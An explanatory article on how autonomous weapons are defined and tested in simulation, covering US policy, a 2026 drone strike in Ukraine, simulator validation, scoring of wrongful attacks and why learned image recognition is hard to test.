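# Testing autonomous weapons in realistic simulations: what the results can and cannot show

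## Autonomous weapons and the way weapons are tested

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages (uses force against) targets without further action by a human operator. This definition follows the US Department of Defense's policy on such weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. Armed forces want to know how an autonomous weapon will behave in war before they deploy it. They increasingly test it in simulators, because trials with real weapons on real ground are few, costly and sometimes dangerous. How far a simulated result can be trusted depends partly on which decisions are left to the weapon and partly on the kind of test used.

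### What makes a weapon autonomous

The directive sorts weapons by who picks the target, not by how advanced the technology is. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track candidates, rank them, time the shot and steer the last part of the flight. "Fire and forget" missiles, which need no guidance from the operator after launch, therefore count as semi-autonomous, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. A remotely operated platform is a vehicle, vessel or aircraft that someone actively controls from elsewhere. The label describes how the platform is steered, not how targets are selected, so a remotely operated vehicle can carry a semi-autonomous missile.

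Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised. They can fire without a person's approval, but a person can watch them and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. People in the field often call semi-autonomous weapons "human in the loop", supervised autonomous weapons "human on the loop" and other autonomous weapons "human out of the loop".

The hard cases depend on what counts as a specific group. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank does not. An operator who sends a missile against the tank column on a certain road has therefore selected the target. If the operator instead sends a drone to find any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous, because the operator has selected only a category.

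Other bodies use similar definitions, but none is generally accepted. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a gap exposed by the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. The 2023 US directive is under revision after the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Contrary to what many people suppose, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. The phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in the department's policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

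Automatic air defences have fitted the definition for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that ships have carried since about 1980, can detect an incoming missile, track it and open fire without a command for the individual shot. A sailor supervises and can stop it. Phalanx is therefore a supervised autonomous weapon, and its task is narrow because it searches only for fast objects on a course that threatens the ship. The directive requires a special senior review for most other autonomous weapons, but it exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attack, provided that they fire at equipment and not at people.

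Many recent drones complete an attack on their own after a human chooses the target. The Bumblebee, an American-supplied drone used in Ukraine, can do everything after that choice, including the final strike, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. It is useful mainly because the software keeps tracking the target when jamming cuts the radio link. Russia and Ukraine both use it routinely, and it is semi-autonomous under the directive.

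On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone that seems to have chosen its own target killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, drawing on a New York Times investigation, describes a small fixed-wing aircraft with a camera and no radio link to its operators, who had launched it towards a petrol station 14 km behind the front. Its software selected what to hit, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise, but the drone missed and struck the wall of an apartment building. Investigators could reconstruct this much because the drone's computer, a consumer module that sells from $249, was not encrypted.

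Accounts differ in how much weight they give to the machine's role. Ruberry (2026) calls the drone fully autonomous in the headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) emphasises that operators directed the drone towards the petrol station before the software selected a specific target. If the petrol station was the target and the software only chose which part of it to hit, the drone was arguably working as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operators sent it to find anything that looked like a propane tank, it was autonomous. The code shows what the drone could recognise, but it does not establish which of these the operators intended.

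A weapon needs different trials depending on whether it is interpreted as semi-autonomous or autonomous. For a semi-autonomous weapon, testers mainly need to establish whether it hits the target the operator picked. For an autonomous one, they must also find out what, if anything, it attacks when several things look like a target or when no target is present.

### What a weapons test is for

A test gathers data on how a system behaves under stated conditions, and an evaluation judges the data against stated criteria. In September 2026, according to Hindustan Times, Ukraine's defence ministry required each AI-guided drone to detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away, lock on to it and hit it while the pilot kept both hands off the controls. A drone that passes can do that task on that test range. Passing would not show whether the drone can keep its lock when a bus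 crosses in front of the vehicle, because the task as described did not include that situation.

Commanders, engineers and officials want different things from tests. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises the department's test teams, lists aims from general American test policy. Tests should help manage risk, measure technical progress, and establish whether a system is effective (it accomplishes the mission), suitable (troops can use it and keep it working), survivable and lethal.

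Developmental testing helps engineers find and fix faults while they are building the weapon. Testers often isolate one part, for instance by running the camera software on recorded footage. In operational testing, typical users operate the complete system in realistic conditions before it is fielded. A failure in developmental testing shows engineers what to change, and the result no longer applies once they change the design, while a failure in operational testing counts against fielding the weapon. The directive requires both kinds of testing, under realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts.

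Traditionally the two are separate stages, one after the other. The guidebook recommends that they overlap for autonomous systems, with testers involved from the time someone first writes the weapon's requirements. One practical reason is that requirements for autonomous behaviour often turn out too vague to test. Engineers also have to design in the means of observing what the software is doing, because they cannot easily add these to a finished weapon.

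A simulator needs checks of its own before anyone relies on it, and three terms cover them.

- **Verification** asks whether the simulator does what its designers specified. It would catch a programmer who entered wind speed in knots where the equations expect metres per second.
- **Validation** asks how accurately the simulator reproduces the real world for a stated purpose. Testers might fly a real drone in a measured crosswind and compare its path with the simulated one. A simulator can pass verification and fail here, because a program can carry out the wrong equations perfectly.
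- **Accreditation** is an official decision that the simulator is good enough for one stated use.

According to the guidebook's summary, American policy requires verification, validation and accreditation for any simulation that supports a Defense Department decision, and ties accreditation to a specific intended use. A simulator accredited for predicting a drone's range is therefore not automatically accredited for predicting which vehicles the drone will attack. Engineers also speak of verifying and validating the weapon itself, so a statement that a programme has "completed V&V" is of little use unless it's clear whether it refers to the weapon or the simulator.

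### Live, virtual and constructive testing

Military testers classify tests by how much in them is real. In live testing, real people operate real systems. For example, a crew launches an actual drone at an old tank on a range. Even these tests are partly staged, since the tank is empty and a unit from the same army plays the enemy. In virtual testing, real people operate simulated systems. An operator sits at a console while a computer simulates the drone, its video feed and the battlefield. In constructive testing, simulated people operate simulated systems. Software controls the drones, the tank crews and the bystanders, and the tester only sets the starting conditions. Because no human has to keep up, a constructive simulation can often run faster than real time, and many copies can run at once.

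An autonomous weapon fits this scheme a little awkwardly because the decisions are made by a program, which is neither a real person nor a simulated one. The same target-recognition program can run in all three kinds of test. In a constructive run, it may be the only real component, receiving simulated camera images and steering a simulated aircraft. A test can also mix real and simulated parts, such as when a real drone flies over an empty field while a computer adds tanks to its video feed. The large numbers in reports of simulated testing usually come from constructive runs, which have no real operator and so cannot show how a tired soldier would set up the weapon or when that soldier would intervene.

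Simulation is appealing partly because it is much faster than live testing. Suppose a team wants to test a drone over five types of terrain, in four kinds of weather, against three types of target and ten arrangements of decoys. That makes 600 combinations, and repeating each one 30 times makes 18,000 runs. At two live flights a day and 250 working days a year, the programme would take 36 years. If each simulated run takes five minutes and the team can do 100 at a time, it would take 15 hours. These figures are invented, but a real programme's figures could differ a good deal and still leave a similar gap.

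Live testing is limited by more than time and money. Writing as chief scientist of the Pentagon's operational test office, Werner (2023) says in *Towards an Enterprise All-Domain M&S Environment for T&E* that comprehensive live testing of the newest systems is impossible for environmental, financial, safety, secrecy and ethical reasons. A weapon that misjudges its target can kill the people running the trial. Foreign governments can use satellites and listening posts to observe an open-air test and learn the weapon's signals and tactics. Many weapons can travel beyond the land and airspace that an army can close off, and heavy jamming may disturb civilian aircraft and telephones nearby. Testers also cannot stage some situations, such as a crowd fleeing past the target or a mass attack by an enemy's actual missiles.

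Werner also argues that a few well-established physical laws, combined with a limited number of live observations, can predict performance in conditions that no live test covered. NASA, for example, tests scale models of aircraft in a wind tunnel and predicts how the full-size aircraft will fly using an airflow model that it keeps checking against the tunnel data. Since the United States stopped underground nuclear tests in the 1990s, it has judged the condition of its warheads with simulations that scientists check against current experiments and records of the old tests.

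Both precedents are impressive, but they rest on physics. They give much stronger support for simulating how a munition flies than for simulating which targets it will select, because nobody has comparable laws for how a trained image classifier will label a strange scene or what an enemy will try next. Werner concedes that combat data may prove the models wrong despite every effort, and wants testers to be ready to correct them quickly. This is sensible, but the correction would come after the weapon had been used in combat.

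### From a simulated result to a claim about war

Engineers can easily predict how a timed fuze will behave at settings they haven't tested. The fuze sets off a shell a chosen number of seconds after firing. Its main input is one number, and the same setting gives very nearly the same delay each time. Engineers can test the shortest setting, the longest and a few between, repeat the series in heat and cold, and measure the scatter. Because the delay changes smoothly, results at five and ten seconds let them predict the result at seven. Prediction is harder for a drone that recognises vehicles through a learned component, which gets its rule for telling a tank from a tractor from training on data or simulated experience, not from a programmer. Its input is a camera image, made up of hundreds of thousands of brightness values. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman says in UNN's *Without GPS and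 constant communication* that such software compares the camera's images with examples loaded beforehand and steers towards a match, without understanding the situation as an operator does. A drone that recognises a tank at noon and at dusk may still miss the same tank in mid-afternoon with a branch across the turret, so testers cannot predict the untested cases as they can with the fuze.

Suppose such a drone attacks the right vehicle in 990 of 1,000 simulated runs, and its maker concludes that it will do so about 99 times in 100 in war. The simulated result supports that conclusion only if every condition below is met, and exceeding one does not make up for falling short on another. For example, a million runs in a simulator whose snow does not look like real snow on camera would give a very precise estimate of the drone's behaviour in the simulated snow, but not necessarily in real snow.

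1. The simulator reproduces whatever the weapon's software reacts to, and the software in the simulator behaves like the software in the weapon.
2. Behaviour in the situations that testers tried carries over to similar situations that they did not try.
3. The runs are numerous enough for a rare failure to show itself. A fault that strikes once in 10,000 runs will probably stay hidden in 1,000.
4. The scenarios, meaning the specified situations that testers put to the weapon, resemble those of actual use and occur in roughly the same proportions.
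5. Testers have also hunted for failures deliberately, since a sample of ordinary situations seldom contains the odd combination that fools the weapon.
6. Simulated results agree with live ones where both exist, closely enough for the claim in question.
7. The simulation allows for enemies who study the weapon and try to deceive it, for smoke, dirt and jamming, and for operators who trust it too much or too little.
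8. The weapon that troops take to war is still the one that testers examined, with the same software and in the kind of place for which they tested it.
9. Simulated runs, live trials and engineering analysis fit together in one argument, and do not all lean on the same unchecked assumption.
10. Someone other than the developer can demand the evidence, examine it and refuse the weapon.

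## How a simulated weapons test is built and run

A simulated test begins with a question that testers can answer by counting. The example munition used here is an invented loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that flies over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. It searches 10 square kilometres for armoured vehicles, flying at 30 metres a second for up to 20 minutes, and a learned component identifies the vehicles in camera images. It attacks without further approval. Its operator chooses only a category of target, so it is autonomous under the US directive.

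The testers want to show, with 95% confidence, that the munition makes fewer than one wrongful attack per 1,000 searches. This means that if the true rate is one in 1,000 or worse, the munition should have at most a 5% chance of passing. The rate is higher when measured per attack if some searches end without an attack. For example, if the munition attacks in only one search in five, one wrongful attack per 1,000 searches is one in every 200 attacks.

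The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems recommends that the requirements state from the start which decisions the weapon must make, what information it needs to make them, how to judge them, and in what conditions all this applies. The guidebook covers testing from the first models of a weapon to checks after delivery. It treats simulation as a complement to live testing and disclaims any guarantee that its methods are sufficient.

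### Building the simulated world

The example munition's situations vary in 15 factors with five levels each:

- weather: light, rain or snow, wind, visibility
- ground: vegetation, buildings, slope, surface colour
- bystanders and clutter: civilian vehicles, pedestrians, friendly vehicles, wrecks
- enemy: number of armoured vehicles, camouflage, jamming

Wind, for instance, might be calm or blow at 5, 10, 15 or 20 metres a second. The guidebook includes most of these factors and puts the number of possible conditions for a real system in the billions to trillions.

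A simulated test cannot reveal a failure caused by something the simulator leaves out. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a civilian drone that was following a person on an electric scooter when a dog crossed the path. The drone switched to following the dog and crashed in the woods. A simulator without animals would never have produced that crash, however many times the developers ran it.

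The guidebook lists several types of model, and a test of the example munition could use all of them.

- **System models** represent the munition's body and equipment, such as how tightly it turns and how much detail its camera resolves.
- **Environmental models** represent the world around it, including cause and effect. Trees hide a tank, and an explosion sends pedestrians running.
- **Cognitive models** are simplified stand-ins for the decision software. One might assume that the munition recognises a tank at 800 metres nine times in ten.
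- **Cognitive simulations** imitate the decision process itself, from interpreting the sensor data to choosing an action.

The guidebook's other types describe whether a simulation runs in real time or faster, and whether real or simulated people are at the controls.

Cognitive models are useful early on, before the real software exists. But a model that assumes the munition recognizes its target nine times in ten won't show that the munition mistakes tractors for tanks, unless someone already knew this and included it in the model. Testers therefore need the actual software to support the claim about wrongful attacks. The guidebook recommends using exactly the code that runs in the weapon where practical. Developers may be unwilling to hand over the code or the description of its connections, so the department may have to negotiate access in the contract.

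Once connected, the software and the simulator work in a loop. The simulator draws what the camera would see from the munition's current position. The software labels the objects in the image and returns a steering command or a decision to attack. The system model moves the munition accordingly, the environmental model moves everything else, and the simulator draws the next image. At 20 images a second, a full search repeats this loop 24,000 times.

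AFSIM, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling, is the main American framework for simulating whole missions. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) manages it and gives it free to US government agencies and eligible defence companies, according to DSIAC (2023), a Pentagon information centre. Analysts write a scenario in plain text, load ground heights and atmospheric effects from standard data files, and add plug-ins for behaviour the framework lacks. AFRL's *Advanced Framework for Simulation Integration & Modeling* (2022) describes each simulated platform as an assembly of sensors, weapons and "movers", which govern its motion. Simulated forces can act on what their sensors detect instead of the true state of the battlefield, so they can be wrong about where the enemy is.

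AFSIM suits questions such as how many of twelve munitions get past an air defence. Testing image recognition also requires realistic pictures, which engineers often produce with video-game software such as Unreal Engine or Unity. CARLA, a widely used simulator for self-driving cars, runs on Unreal Engine.

The choice of simulator can change whether a system passes a test. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a lane-keeping system that drove the same road in three simulators. The car reached its destination each time, but it failed the test in two simulators and passed in the third. Testers cannot tell from these results alone which simulator is right, and have to validate the simulators against the real world to find out.

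### How much of the weapon is real

The cheapest set-up runs only the munition's software, on ordinary computers, and simulates everything else. Most of the evidence about rare failures has to come from this set-up because the others are too slow. However, software-only tests cannot show whether the munition's own small computer, which may be slower and hotter than a machine in a data centre, reaches its decisions in time.

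To check that decisions arrive on time, engineers put the weapon's processor in the loop, as the guidebook recommends. The real onboard computer, with its actual memory and network connections, receives simulated images and sends back commands while the simulation runs in real time. Engineers can also connect a real camera or real control surfaces, which they call hardware-in-the-loop testing.

Testers can also put a human in the loop, which here means that a person takes part in the test, not that the weapon needs approval to attack. The example munition needs no approval, but somebody still draws its search area and may be able to call off the mission. The US Navy's Joint Simulation Environment in Maryland is a large facility for tests with human participants, with cockpit simulators inside domed displays. *Navy F-35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets* (Fletcher, 2026)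 reports that F-35 pilots there have used tablets to direct several uncrewed combat aircraft at once. Pilots can fly more missions there in a week than on open-air ranges in a year, according to the Navy statement in Southern Maryland News Net's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics in Joint Simulation*. That is a big gain for training and tactics, but these simulations are still far slower than software alone because they must run in real time for the pilots.

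In a mixed live and simulated exercise, the weapon flies for real while a computer simulates the dangerous parts. The US Air Force and Lockheed Martin did this in a project called Have Remy, which taught software to dodge missiles. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* describes how engineers developed and tested the software in randomised simulations and took only the best-performing versions into the air. The software then flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, against simulated missiles, with human pilots aboard to take over if necessary. The test used a real aircraft in real flight conditions, but the realism of the missiles depended on how accurately they were modelled.

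### Fidelity and speed

Fidelity is how closely a simulation reproduces the details of the real thing. Each detail takes computing time and only some affect the result, so higher fidelity isn't always better. For the example munition, a rough model of the battery may be enough, but the way wet paint reflects a low sun may matter a great deal because the learned component works from brightness values.

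At the end of 2025, the US Air Force was also looking for technology to run simulations 10,000 times faster than real time (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system*). It wanted this for wargaming, where a simulation can represent a whole flight with a few calculations. At that speed, the example munition's 20-minute search would last 0.12 seconds, and a computer would have to draw and classify 200,000 images a second. To run that fast, a team would have to drop the images and assume how well the munition recognises things, which is what the team set out to test. By contrast, DSIAC notes that training software in high-fidelity environments for defence platforms can take months or even years.

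Faster computers don't entirely solve this because, according to the guidebook, decision software may work properly only in real time. Suppose the munition's software takes 40 milliseconds to process an image, and a new image arrives every 50. In real time the software keeps up, and the munition flies 1.2 metres while each image is processed. If the simulated world runs ten times faster but the software doesn't, images arrive every 5 milliseconds. The software can then process only one in eight, and the munition flies 12 metres in the time each one takes. It may now miss targets or steer late for reasons that don't apply to the real weapon.

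Testers could instead stop the simulated clock until each answer arrives. This removes the false failures but may hide true ones, because the simulated munition then reacts instantly, unlike the real one. Adding a fixed delay of 40 milliseconds helps, but a real processor slows down when it is hot or busy. It is probably safest to use the stopped clock for the large batches and repeat a sample of runs on the real processor.

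The guidebook describes a trade-off between completeness and accuracy. Methods that cover huge numbers of situations simplify them, while the most accurate tests are too slow and expensive to cover many. The guidebook recommends alternating between the two. Testers first run large, crude batches on one part of the system, such as the camera and its recognition software. They set aside the conditions in which that part plainly fails or easily succeeds, and use detailed runs to test the rest. If the detailed results disagree with the crude ones, the crude model usually has a flaw, which testers fix before repeating the batch. Then they add more parts and start again.

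This uses the budget efficiently, but it relies on the crude model to identify the easy conditions. If its simulated snow looks too clean, the munition may pass the snow scenarios and nobody will examine them in detail. A careful team would therefore also run a random sample of the "easy" conditions in the detailed simulator.

### Running and recording

Before a run, someone has to turn the scenario into instructions for the simulator and the drone. Duvvuru and colleagues break this work into steps and give most of them to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A developer states the aim of the test, and the system drafts a description of the surroundings, the mission and the properties to measure. After a person reviews the draft, the system writes one script to configure the simulator and another to give the drone its mission. Simple rules catch invalid values, such as an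 altitude above 400 feet, before the simulation starts.

Each run also needs a random seed, the starting number from which a program generates its apparently random values. The seed fixes the gusts of wind, the movements of the pedestrians and the noise in the camera image. Testers can study a failure by replaying the run with the same seed. They need a different seed for each run when estimating how often failures happen, because reusing one would only repeat the same events.

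Running a simulated test again with the same scenario, software and seed often gives a different result. Computers round numbers, and when several processors share the work, the order in which they finish can vary. The resulting small differences build up over a run. Engineers call a test "flaky" if its result changes when it is repeated. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, cite measurements on self-driving software in which up to 74% of tests in some set-ups were flaky by one definition. About a third of the driving scenarios in a study of CARLA were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports flakiness of only 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a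 failed test.

The spread is so wide that a figure from one simulator is a poor guide to another, and testers have to measure their own. They can decide in advance how much variation between repeats to tolerate, as *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) does for cars and pedestrians at a simulated T-junction. For the example munition, a tolerance on its flight path would not be enough, because two paths a few centimetres apart give slightly different images, and the software may label a borderline object a tank in one image and a tractor in the other.

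A recording that contains only "pass" or "fail" does little to help testers find out why the weapon passed or failed. In *AutonomyLens*, Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) propose a trace that records the vehicle's movements and internal state alongside the state of its surroundings at each moment. For the example munition, the trace would include the images, the label and confidence that the software gave each object, and the true identity and position of everything nearby. Testers could then see, for example, that the munition dived at a lorry because the software had labelled it a tank two seconds earlier, when a tree hid the cab.

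### Scoring a run

Weapons are easier to score in a simulator than on a battlefield because the simulator placed every object and has a record of them, called the ground truth. A scoring program can look up what the munition hit and compare it with a rule. People have to write that rule, and commanders, military lawyers and testers should agree on it before the first run, when nobody yet knows which version would let the weapon pass.

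| What the example munition attacks | How a rule might score it |
|---|---|
| Enemy tank on an empty road | Correct |
| Bus | Wrongful |
| Friendly armoured vehicle | Wrongful |
| Burnt-out tank with nobody near it | Wasted, and wrongful only if the rule counts any non-target |
| Armoured ambulance with a red cross | Wrongful, but a fair test only if the emblem is visible in the image |
| Tank whose crew is surrendering | Wrongful, but only a simulator that models surrender can test it |
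| Enemy tank beside an occupied house | Depends on a judgement about proportionality |

Whether attacks on wrecks count as wrongful could decide the result, even with the same weapon, simulator and runs. Suppose that in 10,000 searches the munition attacks two civilian lorries, two friendly vehicles and nine wrecks. Without the wrecks, it has made four wrongful attacks, which is few enough to support the claim with 95% confidence. Including them brings the total to 13, which is more than one per 1,000, so the munition fails.

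Some legal rules are easy to check automatically because they depend on facts. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) test software that plans medical evacuations. In one of their examples, an aircraft flying under a protective medical marking carries ammunition across the front line. A program can check the marking, cargo and position and refuse the flight, but it cannot determine whether the act is also perfidy (abusing a protected status to betray an enemy's trust), because that depends on intent.

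Proportionality is even harder to assess. The law of war forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A simulator can estimate how many people in the house the warhead would injure, but it has no true value for the military advantage, which depends on the commander's plans and on what the tank would otherwise have done. There is also no agreed way to weigh the harm against the advantage. Because proportionality depends on what the attacker could expect, an attack may have been disproportionate even if it happens to kill nobody, and may have been proportionate even if it kills a family in a cellar nobody knew about.

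Testers can get a measurable result by replacing the law with a numerical limit, such as no attack when the camera shows more than two civilians within 50 metres. Such a limit may be sensible and is easy to test. But passing the test shows only that the munition obeyed the limit, and in some cases an attack that is allowed under the limit will be forbidden under the law, or the reverse. The guidebook acknowledges the wider problem that requirements do not spell out ethical behaviour in a testable form, and that some combat scenarios have no established correct answer.

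Alternatively, a panel could review the doubtful runs. This relies on judgement, and experts who assess self-driving tests draw on their own experience and can be subjective, according to *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*. If the panel's members score the runs separately, testers can at least report how often the members disagree. Including the doubtful runs in the wrongful-attack rate as if the ground truth had settled them would be misleading.

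### What the results show directly

Simulated tests are most useful when they produce a fault that engineers can reproduce. If the munition dives at a snow-covered bus, engineers can replay the run, change the bus or remove the snow, and find out what the software reacted to. This is harder, but still possible, when the failure doesn't occur on every run. Valle and colleagues shorten a failing test by removing parts of it and running the rest several times to check statistically that the same failure still occurs. They tried this on software that assigns lifts in a building and on a small wheeled robot. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the cuts had also removed sources of random variation.

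Simulation also allows a fair comparison between software versions, since both can face the same scenarios with the same random seeds. Suppose the old version makes 12 wrongful attacks in 10,000 searches and the new one makes five, having corrected nine of the old failures and introduced two new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split of nine to two or better in the new one's favour would happen by chance about 3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real, at least in the simulator. Engineers would still want to examine the two new failures. Many of the simulator's errors affect both versions alike, so they distort a comparison less than they distort an estimate of the true rate. The exception is when the new version was trained on the same simulator, because it may have learned the simulator's quirks.

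Finally, simulated tests can find limits early, while they are still cheap to fix. Runs in steadily thicker fog might show that the munition recognises tanks only within 300 metres, when it is too late to turn towards them. Engineers can then change the camera or restrict the weapon to clear weather before anyone builds a prototype. The US Army Research Laboratory simulates how its robots respond to terrain, sensor inputs and threats before live testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming*. The recognition distance may be longer or shorter in real fog than in the simulation. But there is little reason to give a live trial to a munition that fails even in the simulator's easy conditions.

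## Why test results say less about learning systems than about simple ones

Engineers can predict a timed fuze's delay at untested settings from a few tests. The same approach doesn't work for a drone that recognises vehicles, because the usual methods of predicting behaviour in untested cases depend on conditions that a learned component doesn't meet.

### Interpolating between tests

Suppose testers fire an unguided rocket many times at 2 km and at 4 km, and find average misses of 4 metres and 12 metres. They can estimate the average miss at 3 km without firing there by interpolation, which here means drawing a straight line between the two results and reading off 8 metres. The true curve may bend away from the line, but the equations of flight limit how sharply. If the slope changes by at most 1 metre per kilometre for each extra kilometre of range, a standard formula caps the error at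 the square of the distance between the two test ranges, times that limit, divided by eight, which gives 2² × 1 ÷ 8 = 0.5 metres. The average miss at 3 km is therefore between 7.5 and 8.5 metres, and the same cap applies at every other range between the two tests.

So tests at two distances are enough to cover every distance between them. This works because only the distance varies, the miss changes smoothly with it, and a physical model limits how far the miss can depart from a straight line between the two results. Without that limit, the same two results would be compatible with a miss of 200 metres at 3 km.

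The performance of physical systems can also change abruptly, but engineers usually know where to expect it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of aircraft and shells, whose performance can change rapidly near Mach 1, the speed of sound. Testers can run extra tests near that speed.

Simple software allows a different shortcut, even though its behaviour often isn't smooth. Suppose a safety switch keeps a warhead unarmed until the munition has flown 300 metres. The program contains one comparison, so it treats all distances on the same side of 300 metres alike. Testers can reasonably stop after trying 299 metres, 301 metres, and one value well inside each range.

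According to the AI guidebook, testers can comprehensively test a system with very many possible states only if they can describe the limits within which it will operate, interpolate between tests, and extrapolate beyond them. It concludes that this is no longer feasible for many AI components.

### What goes wrong with a learned component

*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) contrasts earlier autonomous machines, whose designers modelled the physics of the vehicle and its surroundings, with learning systems, which infer statistical patterns from examples. An image-recognition network may have hundreds of millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and these generally have no straightforward meaning. No equation describes how the network's confidence that it sees a tank changes as the sun goes down.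 The Department of Defense's AI guidebook warns that in most cases no theory predicts where a learning system's behaviour will change sharply, as an aircraft's does near Mach 1. Unacceptable behaviour may occur at scattered points among ordinary conditions, not only at the extremes where testers would look first.

The number of possible inputs is also enormous. For an image of only 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, the number of possible images is larger than a one followed by 24,000 zeros. Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs make the same point in *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)* about a simple obstacle-avoidance system that uses a camera. An autonomous weapon's own history adds further possibilities. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, include the contents of the machine's memory, the mission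 and the available courses of action among the factors that multiply the possibilities. The number alone isn't decisive, because the rocket also has infinitely many possible ranges, but they lie along a single line and its response to them is smooth.

A small change in input can cause a large change in a network's output. According to *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), Goodfellow and colleagues showed in the mid-2010s that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel an image. Kurakin and colleagues then showed that some of these altered images, called adversarial examples, still fool a network when a camera captures them in the physical world, though a change of viewpoint can make them less effective.

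A weapon's image recognition can fail even if no enemy has constructed an adversarial example, because changes that nobody designed to deceive can have the same effect. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) applied the same one-pixel change to every image, without searching for a harmful one, and it fooled the networks about 30% of the time. In *Lost in Translation* (2024), Shifman and Weiss found that shifting an image by one pixel could significantly change leading models' internal representations for about 40% of test images. A gust that tilts a drone's camera by a fraction of a degree can shift the picture by more than one pixel.

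These figures don't apply to all networks. Shifman and Weiss's own remedy cut the share of images on which a one-pixel shift could change a model's label to below 5%, and lowered accuracy by only 1%. A change in a network's internal representation also doesn't always change the label. Still, testers can't tell from a lower rate of abrupt changes which images those changes affect.

The same instability appears in video from drones. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measured software that assigns a category to every pixel of an aerial image. About 30% of the labels changed from one sampled frame to the next. Some of these changes came from camera movement, but when the researchers compared only points that showed the same spot on the ground, 26% of the labels still changed. A weapon can smooth out some of these changes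 by combining several frames before it decides, so a test of single images may make the complete weapon look worse than it is. Such a test may also make the weapon look better than it is if combining frames delays its recognition of a civilian vehicle.

A network can also identify targets correctly for the wrong reason. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to tell apart ten military vehicles in radar images, then repeated the training and testing with the vehicle blacked out of every image. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 73.3%, still far above the 10% expected from guessing. The network could evidently identify most of the vehicles from the ground around them.

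This matters when the ground changes. In a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, a network trained on two plain scenes identified 96.8% of the vehicles in further images of those scenes, but only 22.8% in three cluttered ones. Blacking out the background raised the score on the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors, but most of the drop remained and must have other causes. A simulator could easily hide this kind of weakness. If its tanks always stand on churned mud and its tractors on clean grass, a munition that has learned to attack whatever stands on mud will pass the test.

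Shaya also ran an experiment that comes close to the rocket example. The input was the depression angle, or how steeply the radar looks down at the vehicle. A network trained on images at 15° and 60° was right 72.6% of the time at those angles. A tester who measured only there and drew a straight line would expect about 73% in between, but accuracy was 57.9% at 30° and 56.9% at 45°. The network had only 230 training images of each vehicle type, so more data might shrink the dip. Anyone who knew the training angles might have expected some dip, but they would have had nothing comparable to the equations of flight for calculating its size. When the training angles were 30° and 60°, accuracy at 45° was 71.3%, much closer to the 76.5% at the training angles.

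Extra training can make some results worse. A network trained on images of vehicles only at 15° identified 22.4% of them at 60°. Shaya then trained it on 60° images of 30 of the 40 vehicle types. Its accuracy at that angle on the other ten types fell to 9.0%, and it labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 types. It scored 68.6% on those 30 types, so a tester who used mostly those vehicles would have seen a large improvement. The same effect could make a weapon confidently identify an unfamiliar tractor as a tank.

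### Randomness and complexity

Learning systems can be hard to test because of randomness or complexity, and a system can have either without the other. A random, or non-deterministic, system can behave differently when the same scenario is run again. Complexity makes it hard to predict from one scenario how a system will behave in another. People often confuse these two problems when they say that learning systems are hard to test because they are non-deterministic.

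A batch of fuzes might fail at random, each with the same one-in-50 chance. Nobody can predict whether the next one will work, but if testers fire 5,000 and count 100 failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is between about 1.6% and 2.4%. Commanders can plan around that rate, for instance by firing two rounds at an important target.

If a trained network's parameters are fixed and its arithmetic is done in the same order, it gives the same label to the same image every time. Testers therefore learn no more from running one image 5,000 times than from running it once, and they still don't know how the network would label a slightly different image.

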